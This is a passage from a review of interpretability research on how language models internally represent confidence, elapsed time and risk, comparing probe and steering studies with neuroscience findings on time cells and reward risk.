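| Stated confidence | 0.52 |
| Probability of the next token | 0.48 |

Question length is a strong baseline here. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, it predicted better than the value neurons on both data sets, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.71 in mathematics. The value neurons' scores are also reported for the best-performing number of retained inputs, which favours them slightly. At the end of a response, their AUROC was mostly above 0.8, so the prediction improves over the course of the response.

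Xu and colleagues also set the value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while zeroing the same number of random entries left it at 74.6%. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 2 affected performance on mathematics and science questions but hardly changed factual recall.

These results show that the selected entries matter for reasoning, but not that the model uses them as an estimate of success. If it did, changing them should alter how confidently it acts, such as how readily it abstains. Some entries of the residual stream are unusually large, and deleting those might disrupt the model whatever they represent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the selected entries may overlap with these large ones, and they call the evidence preliminary.

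They used a similar method to read changes in expected success during reasoning. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the solution several times and counted how often it was right. If the success rate rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the paragraph counts as an unexpected gain of 0.5. A probe trained to predict these changes again needed only a small share of the entries. The researchers call these entries dopamine neurons, after brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected. They trained and tested the probe only on changes larger than 0.3, so it may be much less reliable for ordinary steps.

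The probe was still useful for guiding a search. The models wrote four candidate paragraphs at each step and continued from the one with the highest probe reading. Average accuracy on MATH-500 across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random and 67.3% when the model judged the candidates itself.

### Reading a forecast without sampling it

A model that forecasts a number has a different kind of uncertainty, a spread over possible values. Researchers usually measure this spread by sampling many forecasts. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, tried to read the distribution from a single pass through Llama-2-7B. This model writes each digit as a separate token, so when the probe reads it, the model has not yet produced even the number's order of magnitude.

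The researchers gave the model sequences of numbers and sampled 100 forecasts of the next value for each. They then trained multilayer probes on the last token's activations, joined across the last eight layers. One part of the probe predicts the order of magnitude, such as tens or thousands, and another predicts the value relative to it. Without this split, errors on the largest numbers would dominate training.

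For the spread, the probes predicted seven quantiles, which are values that a given share of the samples falls below. For a quantile τ, an estimate q and a sample y, training minimises the pinball loss:

loss = max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y))

For τ = 0.95, a sample above the estimate adds 19 times as much loss as one equally far below it. The average loss is therefore lowest when 95% of samples are below the estimate.

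On artificial series with values between −1 and 1, the probe predicted the model's average forecast with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average of the series. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the samples contained 90.5% to 91.3%. The probe also predicted the true next value about as well as an average of 20 to 25 sampled forecasts.

The intervals were less reliable on real data. When the training and test series came from the same collections, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of samples. Coverage fell to 82.1% on collections left out of training, and to 67.7% when the probe was trained only on artificial series.

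The probe in this study has to predict the model's own distribution, so it can't score well by predicting the world instead of the model. But a multilayer probe might still calculate its own forecast from the numbers in the series, and that forecast would often resemble the model's. A network trained on the numbers alone would be a better control for this than simple averages. The evidence for an internal estimate is stronger with Llama-3.2, because steering along the curve for the inferred mean changed the predictions as expected.

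### Whether models abstain when confidence is low

In a four-phase study of abstention published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models use such a signal. They used hard factual questions with four options each. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the options are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

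In phase 1, the model had to choose one of the four options. The researchers took the output probability of its choice and recalibrated it on a separate set of 1,000 questions. In another run, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence using one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Neither measure could reflect a decision to abstain, because the model could not yet abstain.

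Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, which the model should choose if no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. The researchers fitted a logistic curve for the chance of abstaining:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty)))

Confidence from phase 1 predicted abstention with a standardised effect about ten times as large as that of any of the other factors, which were difficulty, the wording of the question and how easily a search could find relevant text. Difficulty is the share of 20 other runs, with the options in different orders, in which GPT-4o answered correctly. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain at a confidence of 77%.

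Confidence alone, however, predicted abstention only modestly better than a model that assigns every question the same chance of abstention (pseudo-R² = 0.106). Whether GPT-4o abstains evidently also depends heavily on other factors, or on parts of its confidence not reflected in the output probability.

Phase 3 used steering to test cause and effect. Phase 4 then changed the rule instead of the confidence. The prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and confidence from phase 1 had about as much influence as the threshold. The fitted threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

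threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. At 80% confidence, this gives 46%. GPT-4o therefore abstained about half the time when it was 80% confident and had permission to answer at anything above 46%. It used its confidence, but it did not follow the instruction closely. In an ideal model the slope would be 1. It was 1.05 in DeepSeek, 1.49 in Qwen 80B and 0.66 in Gemma 3 27B.

The behaviour also depended on the prompt. With GPT-4o's instructions, Gemma abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in phase 2. The study therefore shows that several models can base abstention on confidence, but not that models do so under all instructions. The models also had to answer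 immediately, without written reasoning.

### Steering confidence in Gemma 3 27B

Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma for phase 3 because they needed access to activations. They selected 25 questions on which Gemma's best answer had a large lead over the abstention option and 25 on which the lead was small. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, and the options it chose were balanced between the groups. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. They added or subtracted this vector, at up to 6% of the typical length of an activation, while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

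Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence steering, as expected if the model attempts more questions it is unsure about.

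The steering vector might work by changing the model's confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into a choice. To separate these, the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. The two mediators were the shift in probability from the abstention option to the best answer and the change in the curve that relates confidence to abstention. The effect through each mediator is the slope from steering to the mediator multiplied by the slope from the mediator to abstention.

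| Path | Effect on the log-odds of abstaining | Compared with the total |
|---|---|---|
| Redistributed confidence | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Changed policy | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Neither | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total | −0.82 | 100% |

The three paths add up to about 132% of the total effect, which can happen because the logistic function is nonlinear. Kumaran and colleagues say that only the relative sizes of the paths are interpretable, so the 67% commonly attributed to confidence is not a share in the ordinary sense.

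A more serious problem is that the main mediator nearly determines the outcome. Gemma always picked the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option (option 5) was ahead of all four answers. The mediator measures how much steering changed that lead, so it would explain most of the change in abstention whatever the steering vector represented, even if that was only a bias against option 5.

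The choice of questions for the vector leaves the same doubt, because the two groups differed in how attractive the abstention option was. But they differed more in confidence in the answer, which averaged 0.64 in one group and 0.29 in the other, compared with 0.12 and 0.27 for abstention. Kumaran and colleagues chose this contrast to capture confidence as the model uses it when it can abstain. A vector from phase 1, which had no abstention option, would give a cleaner test. If it also changed abstention, a preference about that option could not be the reason.

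Together, the phases make a good case that confidence affects abstention. Steering shows that a direction associated with confidence can control the choice, and phases 2 and 4 show that a measure taken before the choice existed predicts it. The mediation percentages add less support than they seem to.

### A richer signal just before the answer

Stated confidence was worse than output probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it helped predict abstention in all four models even after controlling for output probability. The two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Models therefore seem to base abstention on more than the probability they assign to their preferred answer.

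Kumaran and colleagues looked for a common source of Gemma's output probability and stated confidence in its activations at the last token before the answer in phase 1. Ridge regression predicted the calibrated output probability with an R² of 0.58 and stated confidence with an R² of 0.39. Both predictions were best at layer 37. The activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in stated confidence than the output probability did. Neither measure could be read from the activations at the end of the question, before Gemma had seen the options.

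The first result is expected, because the model computes its output probabilities from the activation at that token. The second is more informative, because Gemma stated its confidence in a separate run, after seeing its own answer, yet part of that judgement was already present before it answered. The researchers conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal signal. The data support this, though the signal could also be several unrelated features that each affect one measure.

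The same activations only weakly predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the output probability. Any remaining information about correctness did not help predict abstention. Gemma apparently abstains based on its confidence and has no separate information about whether its answer is right.

This limits which errors any confidence reading can detect. If the model in the earlier example answered "Sydney" all 100 times, its output probability would be close to 1 and it would probably state high confidence. As with popular misconceptions, only a correctness probe could detect the error, and only if the activations contained some evidence against the answer.

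### The gap between internal and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compared stated confidence, which is easy to obtain, with what probes can read from activations. They tested base and assistant versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They estimated the success rate on each question from 50 answers and trained a ridge probe to predict it. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked for a rating without an answer. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes reached an R² of 0.55 for the success rate and 0.85 for stated confidence on test data.

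The two sets of weights were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its likely accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and that its activations indicate when it is likely to be wrong but its stated confidence does not.

Two probes with perpendicular weights may still measure much the same quantity. Suppose one probe reads only the first entry of an activation and another reads only the second. Their weights are perpendicular, but if the two entries have a correlation of 0.9, the probes' readings do too. Nearly perpendicular weights are also expected by chance, since two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Comparing the two probes' readings on the same questions would be more informative than comparing their weights.

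Miao and Ungar's other comparison avoids part of this problem. They took the difference between average activations at high and low stated confidence, and did the same for high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned in later layers, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same response, they were opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination. The result suggests asking for the rating in a separate run, as Kumaran and colleagues did.

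Steering confirmed that the direction for stated confidence affects what the model says. In Llama-3.1-8B, average stated confidence on maths problems fell from 45% to 18% with negative steering and rose to 86% with positive steering. Vectors made from maths problems also shifted stated confidence on trivia, though only weakly in Qwen. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to decide how far to steer each statement, and report that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

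Xi and colleagues instead trained the model to state the probe's confidence estimate. They sampled 20 answers with reasoning for each TriviaQA question, replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the base model on the edited answers. In one example, the question was which British city was the first European City of Culture. The model had answered "York" with 85% confidence, and the edited version kept the answer but lowered the confidence to 66%. The correct answer is Glasgow, so the new number was still too high.

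On average, though, the training worked well. It reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA and from 0.542 to 0.113 on the other data sets. Using the average reading over all answers to a question lowered the error on those other data sets to 0.099. Labels based on the measured success rate were closer to the truth but gave worse results. Xi and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to report what its activations already contain, but has to memorise anything else.

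## Time: elapsed, remaining and calendar time

Time is easier to check than confidence because its true value is usually available. A researcher can time an experiment with rats, or count the sentences in a text, and compare each reading with the true value in the same units. In a language model, the harder problem is identifying which quantity a reading measures, because researchers call several quantities "time".

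### How populations of neurons keep time

Some neurons in the hippocampus fire at a particular moment after an event, much as place cells fire at a particular place. In *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed*, Cao, Bladon and colleagues (2022) recorded 625 neurons in rats that had to remember an object while running on a treadmill for 8 seconds. They classified 159 as time cells, which fired one after another during the run.

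The researchers tested whether the peaks are spaced logarithmically, so that each comes at a fixed multiple of the one before, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. If they are, the length of each cell's active period should be proportional to its peak time t, and the number of cells that peak near t should fall as 1/t. Averaging over trials can make a cell's active period look too long if its timing varies, so they estimated its length within single trials. Timing did vary more for later cells, but both predictions still held.

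With such a code, a decoder's error should grow with elapsed time, for example from 0.5 seconds after 2 seconds to 2 seconds after 8. In *Distinct Dynamics of Striatal and Prefrontal Neural Activity During Temporal Discrimination*, Kim, Kim and Jung (2018) decoded elapsed time from neural activity in rats as they categorised intervals by length. Precision got steadily worse with duration in the medial prefrontal cortex but not in the striatum, a deeper area also involved in timing. The recordings from the two areas came from different rats.

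Other neurons keep time by ramping. According to *Integrator dynamics in the cortico-basal ganglia loop for flexible motor timing*, activity in the frontal cortex and striatum climbs before a timed movement, and climbs more slowly when the movement comes later. The same pattern stretches or shrinks to fit the interval, so a decoder trained on one-second intervals would read 0.5 seconds halfway through a two-second interval, when a full second has passed. *The amplitude in periodic neural state trajectories underlies the tempo of rhythmic tapping*, by contrast, found that when monkeys tapped a rhythm, activity moved around a loop at constant speed, and the loop was larger for longer intervals.

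Some evidence suggests that animals use these signals. *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments* reports that striatal activity contained enough information to account for rats' judgements of duration, and that silencing the striatum made their timing worse.

### The quantities called time in a language model

| Quantity | Example | Source of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Time since an event | two sentences since the language changed | counting back |
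| Time remaining | 140 tokens until the answer ends | counting, once the answer is finished |
| Progress | 40% of the way through the reasoning | counting, once the reasoning is finished |
| Calendar time | the year 1874 | the text |
| Temporal preference | $20,000 in six months over $100,000 in ten years | the model's choices |
| Denoising progress | 30% of the blanks filled in | counting the blanks |

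None of these is clock time. A model computes the same activations whether a user replies after a second or after a week, unless the text contains a timestamp or the developer provides the time in some other way. ChronoState, a 2026 system, supplies the time through a specially trained channel. An overseer who wants to know how long a task has been running should measure it with a clock rather than infer it from activations.

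### Two timers in the same text

*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (Zhang and Marin-Llobet, 2026) tests whether a model can track two events at once. It uses documents of 48 short sentences in which the language switches between English and German every three sentences and the topic switches between houses and fields every four, with nothing in the text to mark the changes.

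| Sentence | Language | Topic | Language timer | Topic timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Der Fluss ist breit. | German | field | 0 | 1 |
| Der Stein ist grau. | German | field | 1 | 2 |
| Der Wald ist dunkel. | German | field | 2 | left out |
| The chair is heavy. | English | house | 0 | 0 |
| The lamp is bright. | English | house | 1 | 1 |

Each timer counts the sentences since the last change. The researchers left out the topic timer's fourth value so that both timers had three values and every combination occurred about equally often. They trained linear decoders on the middle-layer activations of ten models, taken at the last token of each sentence.

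The decoders identified the language timer's value with 84% to 96% accuracy and the topic timer's with 40% to 53%, where guessing gives 33%. A value of 0 might be easy to recognise from the change itself, so Zhang and Marin-Llobet also tried to separate only values 1 and 2. Average accuracy was 89.3% for language and 59.8% for topic, where guessing gives 50%, so the topic timer was only weakly readable. Before decoding, they subtracted each document's average activation, which includes later sentences, so the accuracies don't show how well a probe would work on a conversation in progress.

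The researchers next tested whether they could remove one timer without removing the other. They found the plane containing the average activations for a timer's three values, deleted it from the activations, retrained both decoders and tested them on new documents.

| Decoder | Intact | Own plane deleted | Other timer's plane deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language timer | 89.7% | 42.6% | 88.8% |
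| Topic timer | 48.6% | 39.9% | 48.1% |

Deleting a timer's own plane removed 84% of the above-chance accuracy for language and 57% for topic, while deleting the other timer's plane removed less than 3%. However, the smallest angle between the two planes averaged 54°, compared with 80° for unrelated planes, so they are not perpendicular. Each plane also contained some information about the other timer. That information must also be available elsewhere, since deleting it reduced accuracy so little.

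The same separation appeared when the gaps between changes were irregular, so it doesn't depend on a predictable schedule. It also held in four models with longer gaps and up to 51 timer values:

| Timer values | Rank correlation with the true value | Dimensions deleted | Lost with own subspace deleted | Lost with the other deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 84.9% | 0.15% |
| 11 | 0.87 | 3.25 | 79.9% | 2.05% |
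| 51 | 0.86 | 3.98 | 84.6% | 4.86% |

About four dimensions were enough for 51 values, much as six were enough for 150 character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Longer timers are slightly harder to separate. A rank correlation ignores scale, so these figures don't give the typical error, measured in sentences.

Zhang and Marin-Llobet then tested whether the models switch languages on schedule. After two further sentences in one language, a switch is due on a three-sentence schedule but not on a four-sentence one. All ten models made this distinction. The difference in log-odds between continuing in the other language and continuing in the same one, corrected for the same comparison one sentence earlier, ranged from 1.78, which multiplies the odds by about six, to 4.14.

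The researchers tested whether the decoded timer produces this effect by moving activations within a timer's plane from the average for one value towards the average for another. A full move gave the intended decoded value in 94.2% of cases, compared with 6.6% for a random move of the same length. This is not very surprising, because the decoder relies on much the same averages. Moving the language timer from 1 to 2 hardly changed the models' continuations. It had a larger effect than an equally large move in the topic timer's plane in only five of the ten models, and the average difference between the two effects was −0.005 in log-odds.

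The models evidently keep track of the schedule, but this experiment does not show that they use the plane to do so. The intervention changed one token at one layer, and later layers could still attend to the earlier sentences. Predicting a switch also requires the length of the schedule, which the intervention did not change. For now, an overseer could use such a probe to estimate how long ago a conversation changed direction, but not to predict or control how the model responds. An ordinary program can count the sentences once it has recognised the change, so the probe is useful mainly for changes that are hard to recognise from outside the model.

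### Counting down to an end

Interventions have worked better when the model has a target length. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a specified word count and last word. They found three attention heads in layer 18 whose combined output grew smoothly as the sentence approached its target length, whatever that length was.

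The model can also infer the target length from earlier strings in the prompt. In one experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and the start of a third. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from prompts whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The heads compare the current position with the target using two aligned curves, as Haiku does with the character count and the line width. Probes built from the heads' outputs also responded near the ends of tweets, table cells and lines of haiku poetry.

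In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the number of tokens remaining in ordinary answers, most of which have no set length. They compared the probes with two baselines: one that always gives the median for the data set, and a countdown that predicts the total length at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token generated. On school maths problems with Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was 70 tokens for the median, 44 for the countdown and 37 for the probe. Across 20 combinations of model and data set, the probe always beat the median, and it beat the countdown by more than a token in 13. In the other seven, reading the activations during the answer did not usefully improve on the first estimate.

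Part of the signal is in the wording of the question. For the same maths problems, a predictor using only the prompt's length and word frequencies achieved about half of the prompt probe's improvement over the median. No predictor can be perfect from the prompt alone, because ten answers to the same prompt differed in length by 30 to 35 tokens on average.

The estimate of remaining tokens can also rise. In Qwen3-4B, it rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", and fell by 0.7 at comparable positions elsewhere. Merzouk and colleagues suggest that a "Wait" without such a rise might reveal reasoning that is only for show. But the probe may have learned to raise its estimate whenever that word appears, which the comparison did not rule out. An overseer would first need to test the probe on cases where "Wait" appears but no extra reasoning follows.

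Adding the probe's direction to Llama's activations made its answers longer, and subtracting it made them shorter. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar effect with directions that lead towards the end of a piece of reasoning. Gentle steering changed the length and altered accuracy by only about 1%, while strong steering made the model repeat itself in loops, so a longer output may contain repetition rather than more reasoning. These readings are most useful for predicting how much computing an answer will need.

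### Progress through a piece of reasoning

Progress is the share of the reasoning already written. Token 4,000 is halfway through if the model stops at 8,000, but a quarter of the way through if it stops at 16,000. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2026) divided maths reasoning into ten equal parts and trained linear probes to identify which part a token was in from its activation. The probes were trained only on reasoning of up to 16,000 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the middle-layer probes, compared with 10% for guessing.

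| Model | Up to 16,000 tokens | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9% | 21.2% |

When the probes chose the wrong part, it was usually a nearby one, so they were more useful than an accuracy of 30% suggests. But position alone is also informative. A simple baseline divides the number of tokens so far by the average total for the data set. On three sets of competition-style problems, with reasoning of up to 16,000 tokens, this baseline missed by 18.5 percentage points for DeepScaleR and 23.7 for Qwen3-0.6B, while the probes missed by 15.9 and 21.1. On longer reasoning, the DeepScaleR probe was slightly worse than the baseline (33.5 against 31.7) and the Qwen3-4B probe was far better (13.7 against 36.7), but only 30 to 40 long examples were available for each model.

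Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues accept that the probes may partly read token position and expected length. They also measured the inherent uncertainty in progress by having each model finish the same partial reasoning eight times. The progress implied by the eight endings typically varied by 2.7 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and 6.5 in Qwen3-0.6B. Both figures are well below the probes' errors, so more accurate readings should be possible.

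The study did not change activations, so it doesn't show whether the models use an estimate of progress. Such a probe could drive a progress bar or detect a run that has stopped advancing. It could not show that the model is getting closer to a correct answer, because reasoning that goes in circles until it stops also reaches 100% progress.

### Years and a reference point near the present

Calendar dates are part of the text's subject matter. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. For most models, the best of three formulas measured each year's distance from 2025 on a logarithmic scale. For two years i and j on the same side of 2025, the formula is

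distance = |log|2025 − i| − log|2025 − j||

By this measure, 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart, while 1815 and 1825 are only 0.05 apart. Distant years are therefore harder to tell apart than recent ones, as distant moments are in the code of time cells.

Linear probes could read a year's distance from 2025 from the activations of ten open models. Early layers mostly reflected the year's numerical value, and distance from 2025 became more prominent in later layers, especially in larger models. Li and colleagues also found neurons whose average activity was lowest near the reference year and rose on either side.

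The researchers fixed the reference year at 2025 for all models. When they instead looked for the region where neighbouring years seemed least alike, they got 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. Separate models that only turn text into vectors similarly crowded distant years together, so the pattern probably comes partly from how much people write about each period.

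Li and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. An overseer might well want to know what date a model assumes when none is given, since an agent with the wrong date could misjudge a deadline or treat old information as current. A reference point in similarity ratings doesn't establish that date. A better test would train a probe on prompts with known dates, apply it to prompts without dates, and check whether changing the activations to shift the probe's reading also changes the date the model gives.

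### Preference for near or distant outcomes

A model can represent how far away an outcome is without having a preference about when it happens. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies both the representation and the preference in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Many of its prompts gave a time horizon, the future moment at which the outcome counts, ranging from seconds to centuries away.

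The result depended on the token position. A few formatting tokens separate the end of the user's message from the start of the model's reply. At the first of these, activations from prompts that led to short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily, but by the last, three tokens later, they formed two clearly separate groups. The time horizons lay in order along a curve, but the direction that represented them kept changing across the prompt until these formatting tokens. A probe for preference should therefore read the last token before the reply, and it may fail if a developer changes the chat format.

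Linear probes distinguished short-term from long-term options with up to 99.2% accuracy, at layer 26. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22 and only weakly at layer 26. Steering at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4, and open-ended answers shifted from immediate problems towards strategy. Stronger steering made the text worse. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call the steering evidence suggestive, but it does show that the layer where a quantity is easiest to read may be a poor place to change it.

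The model's choices were much less orderly than its activations. In one test, it chose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, given a deadline of one to five years. Only the $20,000 would arrive in time, but the model chose the larger sum 47% to 53% of the time, and its choice depended largely on the order in which the options appeared. Several frontier models chose correctly in at least 95% of cases. An overseer could use a preference probe to notice that an agent has begun to favour quick gains, but would have to check the probe against the agent's actual choices, because this model's decisions were inconsistent even though its internal reading was clear.

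### Clocks in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in some of them at each step until none are left, rather than writing from left to right. The model's input doesn't include the step number, but it does show how many blanks remain.

In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) trained small nonlinear networks to predict the share of blanks already filled from a single token's activation in two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream. In LLaDA, R² was above 0.5 at every layer, whether the token was a blank or a word. The average activations for 100 stages of progress lay along a smooth curve shaped like a parabola.

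The researchers then replaced the average activation for the current stage with the average for another, as Gurnee and colleagues had done for character counts. At layer 29 of LLaDA, moving the reading towards a later stage raised the model's confidence in its predictions, and moving it towards an earlier stage lowered it. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect. Using only the two main dimensions of the curve gave nearly the same result as using all of them.

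When Rulli and colleagues changed the reading at an early layer (layer 6), it drifted back towards its original value in later layers unless they had pushed it to an extreme. The model apparently recomputes its progress from the text several times. Similar recomputation might explain why changing the language timer at a middle layer had so little effect in Zhang and Marin-Llobet's study, although they did not follow the timer through later layers.

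The evidence that the model uses this signal as a clock is weaker. Predictions become easier as the blanks fill up, so the average activation for a late stage also contains whatever represents high confidence. Substituting that average near the end of the network could raise confidence directly. A cleaner test would compare stages on texts that are equally easy to complete. An overseer doesn't need a probe to find the stage, since a program can count the blanks. But anyone who reads confidence or risk from a diffusion model should check that the reading doesn't mostly reflect how much of the text has been filled in.

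## Risk: stakes, harm and attitude to gambles

Neuroscientists usually define risk as the variance of a reward, or sometimes as the chance of a loss. If a reward of size r arrives with probability p and nothing arrives otherwise, the expected value is pr and the variance is p(1 − p)r². For a reward of one unit, the two change with probability as follows:

| Probability | Expected value | Variance |
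|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the probability of a reward rises from 0 to 1, its expected value rises steadily while its variance peaks at 0.5, so a neuron's responses at five probabilities across this range show whether its firing tracks expected value or variance. Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Wolfram Schultz tested this in 2003 with monkeys that had learned how likely a drink was after each of several pictures. Dopamine neurons fired a brief burst when a picture appeared, and the burst was larger when the drink was more likely. Some of these neurons then slowly increased their firing until the drink was due, and this increase was largest at a probability of 0.5.

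Yael Niv, Michael Duff and Peter Dayan objected in 2005 that averaging over trials could produce such a ramp from ordinary responses to unexpected rewards, without any signal for risk. Later studies avoided this problem by recording from other parts of the brain. In 2010, Martin O'Neill and Schultz varied the spread of a reward while keeping its average the same, and found neurons in the monkey's orbitofrontal cortex whose activity changed with the spread. Most of these neurons did not track value.

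### Four quantities called risk

Papers on language models use the word "risk" for at least four quantities:

| Quantity | Example | Source of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of outcomes | a coin flip for $100 has a standard deviation of $50 | the stated probabilities |
| Willingness to gamble | the model prefers the flip to a certain $45 | the model's choices |
| Stakes of a conversation | a nurse asks about a child's dose | people's or models' ratings |
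| Harm | an answer could help a poisoner | labels, since outcomes are rarely known |

Stakes and harm can vary independently. A nurse's question can have high stakes even though answering it correctly does good. Harm has two parts, its probability and its severity, and most probes are trained on labels that don't distinguish them.

### Gemma's attitude to gambles

The best study of gambles is *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025). It used Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and began with the model's choices rather than its activations. Every gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied. The model chose between two gambles. The researchers kept the one it chose, replaced the other with a random new gamble, and asked again, for 3,000 choices in all. The prompts did not mention earlier choices.

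This procedure is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of drawing samples from a distribution that nobody can write down directly. It assumes that each gamble z has an attractiveness π(z) and that the model chooses the new gamble z′ with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

If the model picks one gamble over another 75% of the time, the first is three times as attractive and, in the long run, appears three times as often in the list of chosen gambles. Smoothing that list gives a map of the model's preferences over all possible gambles. The map did not match expected utility theory or cumulative prospect theory, the two best-known accounts of human choice under risk, so a single coefficient of risk aversion would probably describe this model poorly.

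Next, the researchers prompted the model to rate each gamble's appeal in one word and recorded its activations. They used lasso regression, which resembles ridge regression but sets many weights to exactly zero, to predict the attractiveness of each gamble from the activations. They then scaled the weights to length 1 to make a steering vector. For comparison, they made two other vectors, one from the model's stated maximum price for each gamble and one from the difference between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety".

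They tested the vectors on four choices between a gamble and a certain amount:

| Gamble | Certain amount | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning $4,000 | win $3,000 | $3,200 |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | win $5 | $5 |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 | lose $3,000 | −$3,200 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | lose $5 | −$5 |

Adding either of the first two vectors made the model choose the gamble more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The vector from words had little effect at the same length. Steering also changed the model's risk ratings of 150 activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses, and what it wrote about them. For example, with the vector from choices added, it called stealing a cable television connection "a slightly more minor offense".

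This is good evidence that activations contain something that controls willingness to gamble, but weaker evidence that risk can be read from them. A certain $100 is the most attractive gamble in the set whatever one's attitude to risk, so the map combines expected value with risk, which the experiments on monkeys were designed to separate. The steering test helps separate them, because the gamble had the higher expected value in only one of the four choices. To read the spread of outcomes, a researcher would have to vary it while keeping expected value fixed, for example by comparing a certain $50 with an even chance of $0 or $100.

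If choices and prices measure the same attitude to risk, the vectors derived from them should also agree. Their correlation was 0.64 at layer 41, near the output, but 0.04 at layer 10 and −0.63 at layer 1. At least in early layers, then, a probe for attitude to risk depends on how the researcher measured that attitude.

### Probes for high stakes

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 training messages, pairing high-stakes messages with low-stakes ones. In one pair, the high-stakes message is about a coastal town that needs evidence against a chemical plant dumping waste in the sea, and the low-stakes message is about a teacher who wants to revive interest in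 a school composting project. The messages varied in language, length and tone so that none of these would reveal the stakes.

The researchers trained probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six other datasets, including doctors' notes, social media posts and conversations in which a model used tools. The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic messages like those in its training set. It did much better than a classifier based on word frequencies and about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that judged the text. Llama-3.3-70B itself did better than the probe when prompted to judge the text, though the paper gives its mean AUROC as 0.929 in one part and 0.970 in another.

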